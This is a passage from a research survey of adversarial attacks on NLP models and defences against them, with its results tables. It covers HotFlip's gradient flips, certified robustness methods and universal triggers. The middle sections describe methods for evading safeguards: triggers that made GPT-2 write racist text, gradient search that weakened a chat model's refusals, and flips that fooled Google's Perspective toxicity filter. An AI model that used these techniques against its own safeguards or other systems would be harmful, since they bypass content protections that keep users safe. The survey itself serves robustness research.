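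| Training | Clean | Real mistakes | Keyboard slips | Scrambled words | Random edits | White-box | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.54 | 19.17 | 12.12 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 | 14.30 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 28.48 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 | 22.92 |
| Belinkov and Bisk's mixture | 34.55 | 30.74 | 32.82 | 34.01 | 12.05 | 7.08 | 25.20 |
| Gradient attack | 37.15 | 23.65 | 31.18 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 | 27.40 |
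| Gradient attack and noise | 37.81 | 30.27 | 29.36 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 | 32.30 |

(The paper prints an average of 15.95 for ordinary training, but its six scores average 14.30.)

Training the translation system on the gradient attack raised its score under that attack from 5.36 to 31.94 and lowered its score on clean text by only 0.39 points. It also gave some protection against types of error that weren't in the training data. The system scored 31.18 on keyboard slips, probably because a slip is a kind of character flip, but still only 7.78 on scrambled words.

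The system in the last row did best on average, in German and Czech as well as French. Half of its adversarial examples came from the gradient attack and half from real mistakes and scrambled words. It did a little worse against the gradient attack than the system in the row above, but it had no comparable weakness in these tests. The average favours it, though, because it had trained on more of the kinds of error in the tests.

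In the white-box column, Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the systems trained on noise by adding that noise to the test text and then attacking it. They considered this fairer because each system was tested on text like its training data. The 7.08 for Belinkov and Bisk's mixture therefore reflects damage from both the noise and the attack.

"Robust" therefore means different things in the two experiments. The classifier faced a stronger search than the one it had trained on. The translator faced the same one-step attack in training and in testing, so its much more impressive recovery was measured on an easier test. Ebrahimi and colleagues do not report testing the trained translators against greedy or beam search, or against attempts to remove or replace a chosen word. The results show that a translator can learn to resist a known attack with little drawback, but not how it would do against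 an attacker who searched harder.

### Proofs that no edit will work

Testing can show only that particular attacks failed, and someone may later find a better one. In the last chapter of the dissertation, Ebrahimi writes that defences for text lacked "provable guarantees". The methods available in 2018 for providing such guarantees handled only simple kinds of layer, which did not include attention.

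A guarantee of this kind, called a certificate, is a proof that no text within a certain number of edits of the original will change the model's answer. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, introduced the first method that gives certain, rather than merely probable, certificates for character replacements, insertions and deletions with a single run of the model. (Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of such edits that turns one text into another.)

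Their method, LipsLev, limits how far one edit can move the model's scores. Let $g(S)$ be the score of the predicted class for text $S$ minus the score of a rival class. They calculate a number $G$, known as a Lipschitz constant, such that

$$|g(S) - g(S')| \leq G \cdot d(S, S')$$

for every other text $S'$, where $d$ is the number of edits between the two. If the lead over the nearest rival is 2.3 and $G$ is 1, two edits can reduce it to no less than 0.3, so the answer is safe against any two edits.

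To find $G$, they calculate the most each layer can magnify a change and multiply the results. In the embedding layer, for instance, a replacement moves the input by the distance between two characters' embeddings, so the largest such distance is that layer's limit. An ordinary network magnifies changes too much for this to be useful. One trained normally on film reviews had a $G$ of about 129, and they could not certify any reviews. They therefore divide each layer by its own limit during training, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below.

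On AG's News, the dataset used in HotFlip's attacks, their most accurate model classified 74.80% of clean texts correctly. The table shows the percentage it still classified correctly when an attacker could make one or two edits.

| Edits allowed | Certified by LipsLev | Correct under the Charmer attack | Correct under every possible edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.80% | 62.20% | 62.07% |
| 2 | 13.93% | 46.47% | Too slow to compute |

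The last column shows how conservative the certificates are. With one edit allowed, the model was safe on 62.07% of texts, but LipsLev could prove it for only 38.80%. Trying every edit took 29 seconds per text, while LipsLev took about a hundredth of a second. The larger drawback is the model's lower accuracy. By comparison, the classifier that Ebrahimi trained on HotFlip's flips was right on about 92% of clean texts. Two edits is also a small allowance, because HotFlip needed more than that on average, even on short texts.

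LipsLev also works only for convolutional networks, which detect patterns in short stretches of text, and the tested models had a single convolutional layer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues give two reasons why transformers, the attention-based networks behind most current language models, are harder to handle. Attention has no fixed limit on how much it can magnify a change, and most transformers process tokens that group several characters together, so one changed letter can alter the grouping. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial from October 2026, still describes LipsLev as a first step into language.

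Another approach, randomised smoothing, does work with transformers. It deletes tokens at random, uses the model to classify what remains, repeats this thousands of times, and returns the most common label. Suppose each token is deleted with probability $p$ and an attacker has replaced $r$ tokens. With probability $p^r$, all the replaced tokens are deleted, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. The attacker can therefore change the share of runs that produce any given label by at most $1 - p^r$.

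For example, if $p$ is 0.9 and the vote is 95% to 5%, five replacements can shift the vote by at most 41 points, to 54% against 46%. The answer would stay the same, but six replacements could change it. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses this reasoning with one deletion rate for all texts and extends it to insertions and deletions.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes a larger share of the tokens from long texts than from short ones, because deleting nine tokens in ten would leave almost nothing of a short headline. With RoBERTa, a transformer, it covered over 50% more edits on average than earlier methods. The paper also reports that the number of altered texts covered grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This gain is less dramatic than it sounds, because each extra edit greatly multiplies the number of possible texts.

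Huang and colleagues say that Abad Rocamora's method has significantly smaller accuracy and guarantees than smoothing. But smoothing's certificates have a small chance of being wrong, because they rest on a sample of votes. They also measure edits in tokens, so one misspelling that splits a word into three tokens counts as three edits. *CluCERT* (2025), which certifies large language models, counts only replaced tokens, so its guarantee excludes misspellings that change the number of tokens. All these methods certify a classifier's label, and none covers a translation.

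Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues ran the model 5,000 times for each text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replaces the certificate with a quick check that needs only one run beyond those that produce the answer. The check gives no guarantee for each input, only that, on average, it will approve no more than a chosen share of inputs, such as 5%, on which an attack has changed the answer. That may suit a service whose users are mostly honest, but an attacker who can choose which texts to alter could look for the ones that the check gets wrong.

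## From character flips to token search, and Ebrahimi's later work on self-attention

HotFlip ranks character flips by subtracting one derivative from another, and the same calculation can be applied to other kinds of tokens. From 2019, other researchers used it to search through whole words and pieces of words. Several named HotFlip as their starting point, so these methods can reasonably be traced to it, though it was not the first use of gradients to alter text.

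### Gradient attacks on text before HotFlip

In the dissertation's introduction, Ebrahimi writes that "none of the existing works use gradients" to create adversarial text. Ebrahimi contradicts this in the next chapter, correctly crediting a 2016 paper with the first white-box attack on text.

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) attacked a network that labels film reviews positive or negative. The network represented each of 10,000 words by an embedding of 128 numbers. For each word it attacked, the method used the gradient to find whether each of the 128 numbers should go up or down to make the current label less likely. It then picked the dictionary word that best matched these directions, ignoring how much each number mattered. The attack made the network mislabel all 2,000 reviews it had trained on, changing on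 average about nine words in a review of 71. It had no rule to preserve the meaning. Ebrahimi gives the example of a sentence that began "I wouldn't rent this" and became "Excellent wouldn't rent this".

Liang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled*, came closer to HotFlip because they took gradients with respect to one-hot characters. Their paper appeared in April 2017, and *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) described its use of gradients that July, five months before HotFlip. But they used the gradients mainly to find the phrases that mattered most to the classifier. They chose the edits in other ways, such as inserting a phrase typical of another class or looking up a common misspelling.

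One of their misspellings, "flim" for "film", changed the classifier's answer from Film with 99.6% confidence to Company with 99.0%. They published the derivatives for this edit, so one can work out what HotFlip would have estimated.

| Flip | Derivative for the old character | Derivative for the new character | HotFlip's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "i" to "l" | −0.0191 | 0.0071 | 0.026 |
| "l" to "i" | −0.0318 | 0.0146 | 0.046 |

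Both estimates are positive, so HotFlip would have predicted correctly that the misspelling raises the loss, but it would have greatly underestimated the increase. If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability, it rose from about 0.004 to at least 4.6, an increase more than 60 times the predicted total of 0.07. When a classifier is almost certain, its loss is nearly flat, and the slope at that point is a poor guide to how steeply the loss will climb later. The flat slope shrinks the estimates for all the flips in a text by a similar factor, so it need not change their order.

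Liang and colleagues therefore had every number that goes into HotFlip's estimate, but they used the numbers to check an edit they had already chosen. The HotFlip paper does not cite them. In it, Ebrahimi and colleagues claim that theirs is the first efficient method for producing real altered texts that also work for adversarial training. This claim is narrower than the one in the dissertation's introduction and fits the record better. By January 2018, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) could write in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* that "various techniques" for white-box attacks on text already existed.

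### One trigger for every text

HotFlip searches for a change to one particular text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) built on it in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* to find a trigger, a short sequence of tokens that pushes a model towards a chosen wrong answer when added to the start of any text.

Their score for a replacement token is HotFlip's estimate in a different notation. Let $e_a$ and $e_b$ be the embeddings of the old and new tokens, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. By the chain rule, HotFlip's derivative for token $b$ is $e_b \cdot g$, so

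$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}} = e_b \cdot g - e_a \cdot g = (e_b - e_a) \cdot g.$$

Wallace and colleagues minimize the expression on the right, because their loss is low when the model gives the answer the attacker wants. They also average $g$ over a batch of texts, so a token scores well only if it helps the attack on the batch as a whole.

They tested the method on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A model must classify whether the second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. The attack put one word in front of the second sentence. The table shows accuracy on the entailment pairs for two models whose gradients guided the search and a third that was not used in the search.

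| Added word | First model | Second model | Third model (not used in the search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.49% | 89.46% | 90.88% |
| "nobody" | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| "championship" | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |

Averaged over the three models, "championship" lowered accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%, and "nobody" lowered it to 0.23%. Accuracy on pairs that really were contradictions fell by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average.

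The dataset largely explains this. In SNLI, "nobody" has a stronger statistical link to the contradiction label than any other word, and the models had learned to rely on it. Wallace and colleagues then picked words by this link instead of by gradients, and "tv" lowered the second model's accuracy to 1.45%. Anyone with the training data could have found a good trigger by counting words. The gradient search was still useful for diagnosis, because it led to the fault without anyone having to guess where to look.

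A shared fault would also explain why the triggers worked on the third model, while HotFlip's flips barely transferred from one news classifier to another. All three SNLI models were trained on the same skewed data, but a flip may depend on how one network represents one misspelled word.

Wallace and colleagues kept HotFlip's linear score but did not try to keep the edits small or preserve meaning. A trigger adds whole words, which a reader would notice at once. When they attacked a classifier of film reviews, they did ban words that express an opinion, since "amazing" in front of a bad review would justify changing the label. The search then produced "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They do not report asking people whether the original labels still held. It seems obvious that adding "championship" leaves the label unchanged, but a reader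 could take "nobody" in front of a sentence as a garbled denial.

The same search works on models that write text. Wallace and colleagues found a trigger that made GPT-2, an early language model, produce explicitly racist statements in 63 of 100 samples. The same trigger worked 58% of the time on a version of GPT-2 three times as large. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that gradient-guided token search could also weaken a chat model's refusals.

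### Training a network to imitate HotFlip

Another line of work kept the character flips and removed the need for gradients at the time of the attack. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019), in *White-to-Black*, trained a network to predict which flip HotFlip would choose:

1. They trained their own classifier to recognise toxic comments.
2. They ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments and recorded every flip, including the text before it, the position and the new character.
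3. They trained a second network on these records to name the position and the new character from the text alone.

The imitator was 19 to 39 times faster than HotFlip's beam search. Its best version needed 5.05 flips per comment to fool the classifier, compared with 4.5 for HotFlip with a beam of 10 and 56 for random flips.

They then used it on Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic comments, whose model they could not inspect. An average of five flips per comment removed the label "toxic" from 42% of 136 comments, although some of these moved only to "uncertain". In a separate check, people judged 87.6% of attacked comments toxic, compared with 89.8% of unaltered ones.

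This result is better than the one Ebrahimi got with news classifiers without access to the target. The task may be part of the reason. A comment is often toxic because of one or two swear words, and any classifier that relies on those words will struggle when they are misspelled. Gil and colleagues did not report how random flips did against Perspective, so it is hard to tell how much of the 42% came from what the network had learned from HotFlip.

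### Using the search to find out what a model knows

In *AutoPrompt*, Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) used gradient search to test which facts a language model has learned, rather than to attack it. Researchers test this by giving the model a sentence with a blank, such as "Obama was born in ___." A wrong answer may mean that the model hasn't learned the fact, or that the wording doesn't suit the model. Shin and colleagues let the search choose the wording.

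For each kind of fact, they put five or seven adjustable tokens between the subject and the blank, then searched for tokens that made the right answers most probable across up to 1,000 known facts. Their score is $e_b \cdot g$. It omits the $e_a \cdot g$ term in HotFlip's formula, which is the same for every candidate at a given position and so does not affect the ranking.

With these prompts, BERT's first answer was right for 43.3% of the facts in a standard test, compared with 31.1% with handwritten prompts and 34.1% with the best earlier method that used one prompt for each kind of fact. The change from handwritten prompts varied widely by kind of fact. Accuracy rose from 0.75% to 55.42% for the kind of music a person plays, but fell from 73.93% to 40.17% for what a city is the capital of. The prompts are rarely readable. The one for an athlete's position, "ediatric striker ice baseman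 defensive", contains several sports terms but isn't a sentence.

Shin and colleagues treat such scores as a lower bound on a model's knowledge. This interpretation needs some caution, because tokens tuned on hundreds of facts might steer the model toward common answers without drawing out any knowledge of a particular person or city. The researchers excluded the answers from the prompts, but they also report that when the training examples are unbalanced, the prompts often just make the most common label more likely.

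### How far to trust the estimate over a large vocabulary

Ebrahimi compared the estimate with the exact change in loss only for characters, and found moderate agreement. The agreement is probably worse when the search chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

Part of the problem is that each estimate equals the true change plus an error, so a search that takes the highest estimate favours tokens whose errors inflate their estimates. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, the largest among the 79 possible replacements for one character would typically be about 2.4 standard deviations. Among 50,000 tokens it would be about 4.2, so more of the tokens at the top of the list would be there only because of error.

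Distance adds to the problem. Write $\delta = e_b - e_a$ for the move from the old embedding to the new one. A more accurate formula for the change in loss is

$$\Delta J \approx \delta \cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $H$ describes how the slope itself changes. The estimate keeps only the first term. If $\delta$ doubles in length, the first term doubles but the neglected one quadruples. The score also has no penalty for distance, so of two tokens that lie in the same helpful direction it prefers the farther one, for which it is less reliable. A large vocabulary offers more of these distant candidates.

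Later methods therefore use the estimate to choose a short list of candidate tokens, then compute the exact loss for each. Wallace and colleagues found that scoring the whole vocabulary takes less computation than one forward pass, so checking the candidates takes nearly all the computation. Shin and colleagues checked between 10 and 100 candidates at each step.

A perfect estimate would always rank the best candidate first, so the benefit of checking more candidates is indirect evidence that the ranking is rough. Wallace and colleagues report that checking more candidates "greatly improves results". Gil and colleagues warn that the estimate "is not guaranteed to be correct" even for characters. Their version of HotFlip with many more exact checks needed 3.2 flips per comment instead of 4.5, but took almost three times as long.

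A more recent comparison suggests that checking can matter more than the gradient. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched for three-word triggers against a film-review classifier. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under each attack.

| How the attack chose words | Positive reviews | Negative reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.0% | 89.3% |
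| Small step along the gradient, then the nearest word | 68.0% | 39.0% |
| Random candidates, checked by exact loss | 11.3% | 20.3% |
| Candidates ranked by gradient, checked by exact loss | 8.6% | 9.3% |

Ranking candidates by gradient worked only slightly better than choosing them at random on positive reviews, but it more than halved the remaining accuracy on negative ones. The weakest method, in the second row, uses gradients in a similar way to Papernot and colleagues, which supports the view that HotFlip's ranking improved on theirs.

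The test was easy for random search, though, because Arockiaraj and colleagues did not ban opinion words in this comparison. Film reviews are full of such words, so a random draw will soon include some, and the random search ended up with "pointless sooooo lifeless". If only a handful of tokens in a large vocabulary worked, random candidates would probably miss them, and the gradient would be much more useful. A person might also hesitate to call a review positive when it opens with those words.

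### Nested brackets and self-attention

Ebrahimi's 2020 study at Visa Research examined whether self-attention networks can keep track of nested structure. In self-attention, the main component of transformers, each position in a text gathers information from the others with varying weights. The study used Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets. With two types of bracket, for example, the language includes "([])" but not "([)]".

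Ebrahimi and colleagues trained small two-layer networks on strings of up to 50 symbols. At every position, the network had to predict all the symbols that could come next. For example, "[()]([" can be followed by "(", "[" or "]". A string counted as correct only if the network's predictions were correct at every position.

Adding a starting symbol to each string greatly improved self-attention's accuracy. On strings of 102 to 126 symbols with two types of bracket, accuracy was 58.82% with the symbol and 0.006% without. The second figure is less than one string in the 5,000 tested, so it may be an average over several runs or a misprint. The better of two recurrent networks reached 73.20% on the same strings, but with three or four types of bracket, self-attention with the symbol outperformed both recurrent networks.

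A simple program can solve the task with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top and removing the top one at each closing bracket. The bracket left on top determines which closing bracket may come next. In the network with the starting symbol, closing brackets attended most to that bracket, or to the starting symbol when the stack was empty. The match was perfect at the lengths used in training. Without the symbol, there was almost no match, even on short strings that the network handled nearly perfectly, so it must have used another method that failed on longer strings.

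Hahn had proved in 2020 that networks in which each attention head looks at only one position can't recognise these languages at unlimited length. Ebrahimi's results are compatible with that, since he tested limited lengths and accuracy fell as the strings grew. In *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) showed that a network of Hahn's kind with $D+1$ layers can recognise strings of any length if brackets nest at most $D$ deep. They also constructed a two-layer network with ordinary attention that computes the depth at each position and then finds the last unclosed bracket, much as Ebrahimi's trained network seemed to do. Both constructions need numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the string. A limit on depth is reasonable for human language, where clauses rarely nest more than three deep.
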